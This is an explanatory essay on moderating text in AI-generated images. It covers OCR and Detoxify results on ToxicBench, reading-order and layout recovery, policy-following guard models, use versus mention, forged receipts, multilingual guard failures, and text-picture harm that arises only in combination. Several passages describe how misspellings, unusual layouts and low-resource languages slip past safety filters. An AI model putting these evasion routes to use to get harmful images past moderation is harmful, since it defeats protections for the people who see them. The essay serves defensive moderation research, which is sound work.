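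### Drawing, reading and judging

ToxicBench uses EasyOCR to transcribe the text in images and Detoxify to check the transcripts for toxicity. Kumar and colleagues report the share of each generator's pictures that Detoxify flagged. They also measured the average distance between the requested offensive words and the OCR output before applying any safety method.

| Generator | Flagged by OCR and Detoxify | Plain edit distance | N-gram distance |
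|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 90.83% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 76.43% | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Infinity | 64.78% | 3.21 | 1.76 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 60.64% | 2.70 | 1.89 |
| SDXL | 49.66% | 5.90 | 2.14 |

The filter is the same in every row, but the share of text it flags ranges from about half to nine-tenths, falling steadily as the n-gram distance rises. With only five generators, this is weak statistical evidence, but it suggests that much of the variation comes from how accurately the transcript captures the words. Plain edit distance ranks the generators slightly differently, perhaps because Infinity draws more extra text than DeepFloyd IF.

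The share flagged is the product of three quantities, provided that the filter flags nothing by accident:

share flagged = share legible × share of those read correctly × share of those judged correctly

Suppose, with invented values, that a generator draws the word legibly in 60% of its pictures, OCR reads 90% of the legible words correctly, and the classifier flags 92% of the correctly read words. Out of 1,000 pictures, 600 are legible, OCR reads 540 correctly, and the classifier flags about 497. The headline rate is about 50% of all pictures, but the filter catches 83% of the legible words (0.9 × 0.92), which is its recall on pictures that could offend someone. Of the 503 pictures it passes, 400 have no legible text.

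ToxicBench does not provide the numbers for this calculation. Both distances come from EasyOCR's output, so a large value could mean that the generator drew the word badly or that EasyOCR misread it. Kumar and colleagues describe the 9% of FLUX pictures that escaped detection as potentially harmful, but some may have been illegible. Human transcription would separate the two causes. For a different purpose, Xin and colleagues had two people transcribe 120 pictures from each of several generators. The human transcripts of Stable Diffusion 3's decorative text differed from the requested words by an average of 19.07% of characters, so the generator alone can introduce many errors when it draws such fonts.

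A better OCR model might raise the ToxicBench figures, since EasyOCR did poorly on decorative fonts and the pipeline can work with other models. But EasyOCR's transcripts of FLUX images already differed from the requested text by less than half a character on average, so there is less room for improvement there.

### Near misses

Moderation can fail even when the OCR is perfect. Kumar and colleagues show Stable Diffusion 3 images in which a slightly misspelled word is still obviously offensive to a person. Detoxify scored the extracted text below 0.1 out of 1, although it had scored every correctly spelled word on the list above 0.9. In the three-part calculation, this is a failure of judging, because the word was legible and the OCR transcribed it as written.

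A small misspelling can greatly change how a classifier processes a word. Detoxify's underlying language model divides text into pieces that it learned from common spellings. A familiar word such as "opening" may be one piece, while "opeming" breaks into fragments that rarely appear together in training data. What the classifier learned about the original word may then not apply. A person can still use most of the letters, the word's general shape and the rest of the sign to recognise it.

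One remedy is to compare the transcript with a list of words or phrases and accept near matches. A filter for "open late" misses "opon late" if it requires an exact match, but flags it if it allows an n-gram distance of 1. It then also flags "open gate" and "open lake", and at a distance of 2 it flags "often late". Each increase keeps every earlier match and can add new ones, so neither recall nor the false positive rate can fall.

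Short words are particularly prone to false matches, because one edit changes a quarter of a four-letter word. Long texts also create more chances for an accidental match, so an edit allowance that works well on a T-shirt slogan could be unusable on a generated newspaper. Comparing a 400-word page with the 437 single words in ToxicBench, using runs of one and two words, takes about 350,000 comparisons. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match, about 30% of harmless pages would trigger the filter.

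An operator can reduce wrongful blocks from fuzzy matching by allowing more edits only for longer words, and by sending near matches to a semantic check before blocking. A VLM that corrects spelling also accepts near matches in effect, but the operator cannot set how many letters it may change.

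## Recovering layout and reading order

An OCR engine that recognises every character correctly still returns only words and their positions, but a semantic check also needs the order of the words. "Coffee before meetings, not after" and "Coffee after meetings, not before" contain the same five words but give opposite instructions.

Layout analysis supplies that order by grouping words into lines and blocks and sorting the blocks. It also identifies the carrier, the object or document the text appears on, such as a letterhead, product label, chat window or street sign. *Hi-SAM* (2024), which presents a model for finding text in images, describes grouping as clustering words into blocks that are coherent both visually and in meaning. Both conditions are necessary because words can be close together and still belong to different messages.

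### A safety sign read across

Suppose a generator draws a safety sign with two panels:

| Left panel | Right panel |
|---|---|
| NEVER | ALWAYS |
| use water | call for help |

A person would read a sign with two side-by-side panels one panel at a time, as "NEVER use water. ALWAYS call for help." A program that reads across the whole sign returns "NEVER ALWAYS use water call for help". It recognizes every word correctly but separates "NEVER" from its instruction and puts "ALWAYS" directly before "use water". A classifier could then block this sensible sign for giving dangerous advice. The same mistake could break up the wording of a dangerous sign, and the classifier could miss it.

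Simple rules can easily produce this error. *Lumos* (2024) describes a system that helps a language model read text in photographs. The system enlarges the box around each word by a fixed ratio and merges boxes that overlap substantially into a paragraph. It then sorts the words in each paragraph from top to bottom and left to right. If the gap between the panels is narrow, the system puts all seven words in one paragraph and jumbles their order. *Lumos* nonetheless reports 92% accuracy for this step.

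*Text Reading Order in Uncontrolled Conditions by Sparse Graph Segmentation* (Wang, Fujii and Bissacco, 2023) observes that most text follows one of two patterns. In column-wise text, a box comes before any box below it that overlaps it horizontally, and columns run from left to right. This rule gives the correct order for the sign. In row-wise text, a box comes before any box to its right that overlaps it vertically, and rows run from top to bottom. This rule produces the jumbled version of the sign, but it would be right for a menu with "Coffee" and "3.00" on one row and "Tea" and "2.50" on the next. Position alone cannot determine the order, because the four boxes could have exactly the same positions on the sign and the menu.

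### How models choose an order

Most systems still rely on geometric rules, according to *End-to-End Text Line Detection and Ordering* (2026). A common one, XY-cut, splits a page along its empty bands, then repeats this on each part until only single blocks remain. Newer methods also use the image or the wording.

Wang and colleagues' model links neighbouring lines of text and predicts which neighbours share a paragraph and whether each line belongs to a column-wise or row-wise region. It examines the part of the image that spans each linked pair to detect borders and colour changes. This raised its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for predicting the region type from 0.802 to 0.819, while examining only the area inside each text box did not help (0.800). *Towards Hierarchical Structure Understanding of Newspaper Images* (2026) also reports that detecting separator lines improved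 reading order in preliminary experiments. A line between the two panels of the safety sign would be similarly useful evidence.

*Reading Order Inference for Complex Document Layouts* (Hakim, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026) uses the wording of the lines to infer their order. A small language model scores how probable each candidate line is as a continuation of the current one, and a second model estimates whether the two lines belong together. The method then links lines into chains, giving each line at most one predecessor and one successor.

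The order in which the program links pieces of text can change the message. Suppose a sign is meant to read "ALWAYS call for help" and "NEVER use water". With invented scores where higher is better, "NEVER" scores −1.4 with "call for help" and −1.6 with "use water", while "ALWAYS" scores −1.5 with "call for help" and −3.5 with "use water". If the program starts with the highest-scoring link, it produces "NEVER call for help" and is left with "ALWAYS use water", which reverses both instructions.

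Hakim and colleagues start with the line that has the largest gap between its best and second-best links. The gap is 2.0 for "ALWAYS" and 0.2 for "NEVER", so the program first forms "ALWAYS call for help" and then "NEVER use water".

On pages where commentaries wrap around a central text, this method found 95% of the correct next-line links, compared with 50% for XY-cut. On 140 modern multi-column pages, it scored 88% and XY-cut scored 75%. LayoutReader, a trained model, scored only 25%, largely because it had learned to order words, while the test used paragraphs. The researchers supplied the correct boxes and clean text, so the figures exclude OCR errors. Short signs also give a language model little evidence about the correct order, since "NEVER use water" and "ALWAYS use water" are both fluent English.

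A third approach orders blocks directly from their appearance. Cui, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RT-DocLayout*, present a compact model that finds, labels and orders the blocks on a page in one pass. It gives each pair of blocks a score S(i, j) for block i coming before block j, converts the score to a probability with a function σ, and adds up the probabilities for each block:

V(j) = Σ σ(S(i, j)), over all other blocks i

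V(j) estimates how many blocks come before block j, so sorting the blocks from lowest V to highest gives the reading order. If the left panel of the sign precedes the right with probability 0.9, the left panel has V = 0.1 and the right has V = 0.9. This method always produces a single sequence, even for unrelated notices, whereas Hakim and colleagues' method can keep separate chains.

### Good scores on pages

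Much of the training data for these models consists of documents. LayoutReader's developers trained it on word-processor files that they had rendered as pages. Cui and colleagues used 38,000 document images, including academic papers, newspapers, slides, invoices and receipts, and bent and tilted them during training to imitate curled paper and awkward camera angles. These distortions prepare a model for badly photographed pages, but not for a street scene with writing on several objects.

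Document parsers now score very well on ordinary pages. OmniDocBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 1,651 PDF pages of ten document types, according to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026). The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) lists benchmark scores of 96.83 out of 100 for its own system and 96.87 for a rival, TeleOCR.

The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) explains that those overall scores average the results for text, formulas and tables. They leave out reading order, which the benchmark reports separately as the edit distance between the predicted and correct sequences of page components, scaled so that zero is perfect. The parser Logics-Parsing-v2 scores 93.33 overall, with a reading-order error of 0.137. On Wild-OmniDocBench, a robustness test that reuses OmniDocBench's source pages, the same parser scores 77.10 overall, with a reading-order error of 0.236, according to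 the Xiaomi report. The five specialised OCR models the report lists for this test have reading-order errors between 0.21 and 0.28.

Some of the measured error may come from the scoring. *RankShift* (2026) notes that one-to-one matching penalised parsers for dividing a page differently from the human annotators, even when the content was right. The latest version of OmniDocBench matches blocks more flexibly, but its maintainers have not published a comparison of the old and new scores.

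Models have more trouble with long, crowded pages. *MosaicDoc* (2025) found that they ordered individual lines well but struggled with paragraphs, especially where a story crossed columns or sat beside an unrelated one. On English newspapers, the paragraph order that Gemini 2.5 returned was mostly correct (74.7% precision), but it missed nearly all of the full order (4.4% recall). Newer models may do better. A moderator would need this ability to check an image such as a generated newspaper page.

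### Text on objects

In a photograph of a street, messages are more often separated by being on different objects than by margins. A café board might read "Free coffee" while a road sign ten metres behind it reads "No parking". The two signs may touch in the picture, and a program that merges them and reads across returns "Free No coffee parking". Lettering may also curve round a cup or recede with a wall. Wang and colleagues show a photographed menu where their model correctly chose row-wise order, but the program still misread the rows because of perspective and a wide gap between the columns.

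Training data for grouping such text is scarce. *Towards End-to-End Unified Scene Text Detection and Layout Analysis* (2022) brought layout analysis to scene text with HierText, a dataset that marks words, lines and paragraphs. The earlier datasets the paper compares averaged fewer than ten words per image and marked either words or lines, but not paragraphs. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ET-SAM*, still describe annotations at several levels as scarce outside HierText.

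The strongest recent result comes from Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism*. On HierText's test images, their model has F1 scores of 90.4% for words, 86.0% for lines and 81.4% for paragraphs. The 2022 model scored 68.6% for paragraphs. Prism detects words, lines and paragraphs separately, then assigns each word to a line by calculating how much of the word's box lies inside each line's box:

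share inside = area of overlap ÷ area of the word's box

The word joins the line with the largest share, if that share is at least 0.3. The program assigns lines to paragraphs in the same way. On the safety sign, "NEVER" has a share of 1 for a line box that surrounds it and 0 for a box in the other panel. But if the detector draws one line box across both panels, "NEVER" and "ALWAYS" both have a share of 1, so the calculation preserves the detector's mistake. Even so, this method scored slightly higher on paragraphs than a trained module that Su and colleagues built for comparison (81.4% against 79.2%).

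When Su and colleagues reduced the shorter side of each image from 2,048 to 1,024 pixels, the word score fell from 90.4% to 82.5% and the paragraph score from 81.4% to 76.8%. A moderation filter that shrinks images to save time could therefore lose small text before layout analysis begins.

Prism groups text but does not put the paragraphs in order, so a system with a high HierText score may still be unable to recover a whole message. HierText also contains existing images rather than generated ones, and generated images may have stranger layouts.

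### Identifying the carrier

Knowing what kind of document an image shows helps a program choose the reading order. Receipts are usually read in rows and newspapers in columns. In a chat window, a message's position on the left or right often identifies its sender. If "Shall I cancel the table?" is on the left and "Yes" is on the right, a plain transcript doesn't show who agreed. The kind of document also matters later, when judging harm, because a document's apparent source affects how people interpret its words.

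Layout models usually label the parts of a page rather than the type of object the text appears on. Cui and colleagues' model has 25 categories, including headers, footers, seals and tables. A header image and a seal together suggest an official letter, but the model has no category for chat windows, product labels or street signs.

Xin and colleagues come closer with their font dataset. They asked GPT-4o what each piece of lettering would suit, such as a wedding invitation or a coffee-shop menu. Those labels describe suitable uses rather than the object in the picture. GPT-4o could give a formal letter in chalk-style lettering a café label, so the dataset cannot be used to measure how reliably a model identifies carriers.

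A VLM could name the object each block of text appears on while it still has access to the whole picture. For the street scene, it might return "café board: Free coffee" and "road sign: No parking". The semantic check would then receive two labelled messages instead of one string of four words.

### Covering what people can read

Xie and colleagues ran EasyOCR and the guard model Llama Guard on harmful images generated by GPT Image 2. When the text was presented conventionally, 9% of the images passed, compared with up to 81% when the presentation was unconventional.

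Rendered text can affect anyone who can read it, so a system that relies on transcripts must be able to read text in every arrangement that people can.

A filter can have a high average score on document benchmarks and still fail to read layouts that people can read. Benchmark pages are meant to represent ordinary documents, but users decide what to ask a generator to draw, so a layout that appears once in a thousand test pages could be common among harmful requests. Operators could test coverage by having people and the filter transcribe the same generated images of harmless text, then counting how often only the people succeed. Reporting results separately for each layout would prevent good performance on common layouts from hiding complete failure on rare ones.

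Judging several possible readings of each picture can improve coverage. For the safety sign, a check could examine both the column-wise and row-wise readings. But the row-wise reading makes this harmless sign look dangerous, so blocking a picture whenever any reading looks harmful would increase false positives. If each reading had an independent 2% chance of a false positive, checking two would raise the rate to about 4%. Trying every order is also impractical, since ten blocks have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

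A more practical system would test only the plausible reading orders and re-examine the image when they lead to different verdicts. It could do the same when it detects a lot of lettering but cannot recover a coherent message. Neither sign proves that the text is harmful, so a closer look is more appropriate than an automatic block.

### Sets of images

Reading order can also extend across images. Suppose a user asks for two slides, and the generator writes "Budget meeting:" on the first and "Cancelled" on the second. If the meeting is going ahead, the slides together make a false claim that neither makes alone. A filter that examines each slide separately will miss it.

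An operator should therefore check images generated together as a set, as well as individually. The system can transcribe each image, join the transcripts in display order, and pass the combined text and the images to the semantic check. When people can read a set in more than one order, as with a grid of posters, the system has to choose between reading by rows and by columns, as it does with the safety sign.

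Checking pictures only one at a time can also cause more false alarms. If a filter has a 2% false positive rate and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one picture in about 18% of harmless ten-picture sets. Blocking the whole set after any flag would frustrate users. A joint check can clear some of these alarms, because the other pictures may show that a suspicious phrase is harmless. It can also find messages that span several images.

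Checking images jointly affects when users can see them. If a product displays each image as soon as it is ready, the user sees the first image before the second completes the message. The operator can hold the whole set until the joint check finishes, or check each new image together with all the earlier ones and accept that images already shown cannot be recalled.

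## Judging what the text says

Even when a transcript is perfect and in the right order, the semantic check must still determine how the words are being used. "Turnip" can be a price label, an insult, or a quotation of someone else's insult. Telling these apart requires a rule and often evidence beyond the words themselves.

### From word lists to written policies

| Type of check | Takes in | Returns | Typical failure |
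|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Text | Any listed words it finds | Flags quotations and misses harm in ordinary words |
| Toxicity classifier, such as Detoxify | Text | A score for abusiveness | Does not cover fraud or false claims |
| Guard model with fixed categories, such as Qwen3Guard | A chat request or reply | A verdict, often with a category | Has no category for some harms |
| Reasoning model with a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard | Text and the operator's rules | A verdict and its reasoning | Is slow and may not follow the rules |

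A traditional classifier never receives the policy it enforces, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. It learns only from labelled examples, so its developers have to retrain it if the policy changes.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes several guard models. Llama Guard 3 returns a safe or unsafe verdict and one of 14 hazard categories. WildGuard answers three yes-or-no questions, including whether a request is harmful, but gives no category. ShieldGemma takes a written rule and returns the probability that a text breaks it.

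Guards also differ in how strict they are. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In strict mode, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 score of 91.4% on the Aegis benchmark and 68.8% on OpenAI's moderation test. In loose mode, the scores are 76.0% and 81.3%. The better mode depends on what each benchmark's creators counted as unsafe, so an F1 score partly measures agreement with their policy.

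The same problem affects comparisons between guards. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 92.1% for its larger model and 86.2% for the largest Qwen3Guard, but tests Qwen3Guard only in strict mode. Qwen reports 90.0% after choosing the better mode for each benchmark, which favours its model. HaloGuard's developers also reviewed 1,420 of their guard's apparent errors and attributed 51.5% of them to incorrect benchmark labels. For example, one benchmark labelled a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful. The developers used their own policy for this review, so some of the disputed labels may reflect differences of opinion.

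Reasoning models let operators write their own rules. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests two open, text-only models of this kind under several policies at once. A text counts as correct only if the model gives the right label under every policy, so a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven independent policies would score only about 48%. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal version. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform these models.

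A guard can receive a policy without basing its verdict on it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which should have changed the verdict to safe. The verdict changed in 82% of cases for Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on and 64% with it off, but in only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a guard built for custom policies. Reordering the rules also reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.65% to 74.23%. In response, Li and colleagues built a guard that must name the rule a text breaks. It does most of its reasoning in internal states rather than written words, which makes it about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with reasoning on. *AdaGuard* (2026) instead prompts its guard to check each numbered rule independently.

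Guards seem to apply new prohibitions less accurately than new permissions. In tests from *SingGuard* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B was correct 73.8% of the time when a supplied rule allowed something it would normally flag, but only 38.0% when a rule banned something it would normally allow. The best SingGuard version was correct 57.0% of the time on these bans. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image guards on changing policies and found average accuracies of 67.8% for GPT-5.4 and 51.4% for Llama Guard 4, when guessing would score about 50%. An operator who adds a rule about fake receipts should therefore test whether the guard follows it, for instance by checking whether the verdicts change when the rule is deleted.

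### Using an insult and quoting one

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Turnips grow underground" uses the word, while "'Turnips' has seven letters" mentions it. Quoting someone is also a form of mention. A protest sign that reads "The minister called us 'turnips'" repeats an insult to object to it, but a word list would flag both the sign and the original insult.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies that opposed them. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words, so a list of banned phrases could easily catch both. When asked whether a reply used or mentioned the hateful language, GPT-4 mistook mention for use 20% of the time. When asked whether the replies were hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of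 them, while the toxicity score from Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, wrongly flagged 20%. Across the hate speech and misinformation tests, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of replies when it had also misjudged the use of the words and 4.5% when it had not. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced these errors. Newer models may do better, but the results show why a check should establish who is speaking before judging how offensive the words are.

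In an image, the evidence that text is being quoted may be visual. A sign might put an insult in a speech bubble or cross it out, and a plain transcript would omit the bubble or the line. Layout analysis should therefore output these markings along with the words.

Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge, because their meaning depends on who is speaking. Chance and Chang tested eight AI systems and Perspective on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, assuming the author belonged to the group. Agreement between the systems and these judgements was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Answering "reclaimed" every time would have been right for about 59% of posts, and only two systems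 beat that, both with definitions added to their prompts.

Adding definitions did not always improve a model's judgement. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, the average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but they attribute this to greater leniency rather than a better ability to tell the two apart.

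WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as a harmful request. Its developers built it for conversations with chatbots, and the posts were not requests. Text on a T-shirt or poster isn't a request or a chatbot's reply either, so guards trained on chats may make similar mistakes with rendered text. Most of the models in this audit are fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, but a newer model would still have to judge a generated T-shirt slogan without a known speaker, and the same picture could later appear on anyone's account.

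### Instructions that would work

Quotation marks do not make instructions harmless, because readers can still follow them. For dangerous instructions, the check has to estimate whether a reader could follow the text successfully and how much it adds to what the reader could easily find elsewhere, neither of which can be determined from a list of hazardous words.

A laboratory notice that reads "Always add acid to water, never water to acid" names a hazard so that people can avoid it. Guard developers try to teach guards to tell such harmless text from harmful text by training them on matched pairs of examples. Qwen pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that have a similar sentence structure, such as "How to make a cake", which stops a guard from treating the word "make" as a warning sign. That does little for the notice, where the alarming word is "acid". *HaloGuard 1.0* describes pairs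 that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intent, which is closer to what a guard needs to judge the notice correctly.

Mistakes in the text can make it more or less dangerous. A wrong step may ruin instructions for something harmful, unless the reader can spot and correct it. In safety or medical advice, a wrong step may be the only thing that makes the text harmful. If the laboratory notice swapped "acid" and "water", it would be just as fluent and use the same words, but anyone who followed it could get hurt. The check therefore needs to cover both the text's purpose and its accuracy.

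Judging correctness takes subject knowledge. OpenAI uses reasoning models that are strong in biology, alongside human reviewers, to detect biological misuse of ChatGPT Images 2.5 after it occurs. A small toxicity classifier could not do this, even with an accurate transcript. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that AI judges need human oversight for subtle harms, so human review remains useful when the models are capable.

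### Forged documents

A receipt with innocuous wording, such as one for two coffees, becomes a forgery when it appears to come from a café that never issued it and someone presents it as real. Checking for forgery requires knowing who the document claims to come from, whether that issuer exists, and whether the person requesting the image may act for it. The image rarely shows whether the requester has that authority, because the café's owner might want the same image as a template.

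Guard models with fixed categories can miss forged documents. None of Qwen3Guard's nine categories mentions them. Its category for non-violent illegal acts covers guidance or advice on committing those acts, which a fake receipt doesn't contain.

Research on document forensics addresses the related problem of telling whether a document image is fake. *DocShield* (2026) deals with receipts, contracts and official notices, where a small edit can change the meaning, such as changing a total from 6.00 to 60.00. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026) separates visual forgeries, which leave statistical traces in the pixels, from semantic forgeries, which look perfect but contradict themselves. A receipt dated 31 June, for example, is a semantic forgery that pixel analysis would not expose. The report's system looks for visual traces with a pixel-based detector and for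 contradictions with a VLM.

Even spotting AI-generated documents is difficult. In *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 specialist detectors and three leading VLMs on 20,000 text-heavy images in 28 languages, including screenshots, documents and news pages. None exceeded 80% accuracy. Detectors that rely on fine pixel patterns struggled with dense lettering, and generators that render text better left fewer traces.

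An operator checking its own generator should look for features that would let a picture pass as real, such as the name of an existing organisation, a seal, a signature or a reference number. It does not need a detector for synthetic images, because it already knows that the picture is synthetic. Looking for contradictions also helps little. A recipient should distrust a receipt with an impossible date, but the operator should worry more about a receipt with no mistakes, because it is more likely to fool someone.

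A label like "specimen" reduces the risk only if it stays with the document. For example, a training slide might show a scam letter that reads "You have won a kettle. Reply today", under the heading "Example: spot the warning signs". The trainees will not mistake it for a real offer, but anyone can crop out the heading. If the letter names an invented company and gives no contact details, the cropped version would be little use to a fraudster. A letter with a real bank's name and a working telephone number would be more dangerous. Printing "SPECIMEN" across the body of the letter makes the label harder to remove, so the operator can allow more training material.

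### Claims about real people

A false headline about a crime could ruin someone's reputation, while "Mayor opens new library" is probably harmless even if it is false. Qwen3Guard's category for false political information, which includes falsehoods about public figures, requires the information to be demonstrably untrue and the falsehood to be deliberate. A guard that receives only the text has no direct evidence of whether a claim is untrue or whether the falsehood is deliberate.

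A model's memory is a poor substitute for outside sources. On PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model answered 29.7% of questions correctly and 51.1% incorrectly without web access. OpenAI did not design the model as a fact-checker, and bigger models remember more, but no model's memory includes events after its training.

Checking a claim with a search tool would require identifying the person, working out the date and comparing the claim with reliable sources. The sources might support the claim, contradict it or not mention it. A lack of any mention is weak evidence that the claim is false, especially for a local story. Even a claim that the sources clearly contradict may not be deceptive, because it may be too absurd for more than a few readers to believe. The operator could therefore reserve the search for pictures that combine a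 real person, a serious claim and a believable format, such as a newspaper front page.

Whether a sentence is a threat also depends on who is addressing whom. "I will beat you on Sunday" is ordinary talk between chess players but alarming in a letter to a former partner, so the wording alone is not enough to identify a threat.

### Whether to show the check the request

The user's request can supply some of this missing evidence. For example, the user might explain that the café is fictional or that the sign quotes a minister. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that a filter needs both the request and the output to avoid missing harmful material. Llama Guard 4 caught nearly three times as many of the harmful pictures in FVH-Bench when it also received the prompt. OpenAI trained its monitor for Images 2.5 to reason about the intent behind a request.

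The argument against using the request to judge the text is that people who later see the picture do not see the request. Users can also easily invent a purpose, which is hard to verify. In HaloGuard's training pairs, the harmless version often has an educational, journalistic or clinical purpose. That helps honest teachers and reporters, but a guard that accepts such explanations will also accept false ones from dishonest users. A request can also contain text that causes the model processing it to make the wrong judgment.

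These considerations can conflict when someone requests a historical propaganda poster. Not all propaganda is harmful. Britain's wartime "Dig for Victory" posters, for example, encouraged people to grow vegetables. A poster that vilifies an ethnic group is harder to judge. A history teacher may have a good reason to request one, but an image of the poster alone can work as new propaganda once someone reposts it. If the image shows the poster in a museum case with a date and a critical caption, that context stays with the text when the image is reposted.

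A reasonable compromise is to let the user's request raise suspicion by any amount but lower it only to a limited degree. For mild material, such as a joking insult on a birthday card, the operator can accept the user's explanation because a mistake would do little harm. For serious material, the harmless context should be visible in the picture, and for dangerous instructions even that may not be enough. This would sometimes frustrate an honest teacher who wants a bare reproduction of the poster, though the system could offer a captioned version.

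### Languages other than English

Guard models often work fairly well in widely spoken languages. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the largest Qwen3Guard, in loose mode, scores from 82.7 to 91.1 across ten languages, with Arabic and Korean slightly ahead of English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* also found that safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

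Performance is much less reliable in languages with little training data. Qwen3Guard officially supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages make up about 94% of its training data. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on conversations in ten African languages, with safety rules based on questions from local experts. The baseline used English for both the conversations and the rules. The second test translated only the conversations, and the third translated both. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

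| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger model | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller model | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

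The last three guards rely on built-in categories, so their low English scores partly reflect a mismatch with the benchmark's rules. Comparing their scores across languages is still informative, and Qwen3Guard's fell by half when only the conversations changed language. For gpt-oss-safeguard, keeping the rules in English worked better than translating them, especially with the larger model. Poor translation may explain some of that difference. Abdullahi and colleagues used machine translation, and in several languages the translated rules scored much lower for quality than the conversations, although they discarded the worst examples.

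A guard can also fail by flagging too much. An early version of HaloGuard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence, because its developers had translated only harmful examples and the guard learned to associate non-Latin writing with harm. Adding harmless examples in every language only partly solved the problem. The smaller released model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts in English, but 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indic languages. A system with those error rates would block most harmless shop signs in Hindi or Thai. The model misses fewer than 9% of harmful prompts in each of these non-English groups, so an operator who measured only recall would not notice the problem.

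Developers can cover many languages with less training data by training a classifier on a few and relying on their similarities to others. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 13 languages and intended to cover 100. An operator could also translate each transcript into English before checking it, but the translation may lose evidence needed for the check. HaloGuard's developers found that leading models tend to turn slang into clean, formal prose, which could make an insult on a poster look like a polite complaint.

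## Harm that arises only from text and picture together

Joint harm occurs when text and a picture are harmful only in combination. The phrase "yellow fever" names a viral disease on a hospital sign, but it can read as an innuendo about sexual preference beside people of a particular ethnic group. Kumar and colleagues give this example in their work on ToxicBench, and none of the toxic-text detectors they tried flagged the phrase. There was no good reason to flag the words alone, since they are harmless in most settings, and a photograph of the people would be harmless too.

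A semantic check that receives only a transcript must treat the phrase the same way in both pictures, so it either blocks the hospital sign or passes the innuendo. More accurate OCR would not help, because the missing evidence is in the rest of the image.

### Why separate checks fail

Suppose a generator draws one of two labels beside one of two mushrooms:

| Label | Button mushroom | Death cap (deadly) |
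|---|---|---|
| "Safe to eat" | Harmless | Harmful |
| "Do not eat" | Harmless | Harmless |

Suppose an image shows a death cap labeled "Safe to eat". A check that reads only the text can stop this image only by blocking the phrase, which also blocks the correct label on a button mushroom. A check that looks only at the picture would have to block every death cap, including those shown with a useful warning. Running both checks and blocking an image if either flags it doesn't solve the problem, because at least one check must still block a harmless pairing to stop the harmful one.

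Adding the text and image scores solves this case. If the text "Safe to eat" and the picture of a death cap each score 1 and everything else scores 0, only the harmful pairing totals 2, so a threshold of 1.5 isolates it.

But there are cases that no sum of scores can solve. Take two signs, "Exit left" and "Exit right", and two pictures of a corridor, one with its fire exit on the left and one with it on the right. Both mismatched pairings are harmful, because they send people away from the exit, and both matched pairings are harmless. Let a(L) and a(R) be the scores for the two signs, b(L) and b(R) the scores for the two corridors, and t the threshold above which the check flags a picture. To judge all four pairings correctly, the check needs:

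a(L) + b(R) > t

a(R) + b(L) > t

a(L) + b(L) ≤ t

a(R) + b(R) ≤ t

Adding the first two lines gives a(L) + a(R) + b(L) + b(R) > 2t. Adding the last two shows that the same sum is at most 2t. These contradict each other, so no choice of scores and threshold works, however good the two separate models are.

More elaborate formulas also fail if raising a score never removes a flag. Replacing the lower-scoring corridor in its harmful pairing with the other corridor makes the sign correct but does not lower the picture score, so the check still flags the image.

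An effective check must measure something that depends on both the text and the picture, such as whether the direction on a sign matches the side the door is on. News photographs can pose the same problem, since swapping the captions of two genuine photographs can make both captions false. Zhu and colleagues cite NewsCLIPpings, an earlier benchmark of misleading image-text pairs.

### Matched memes

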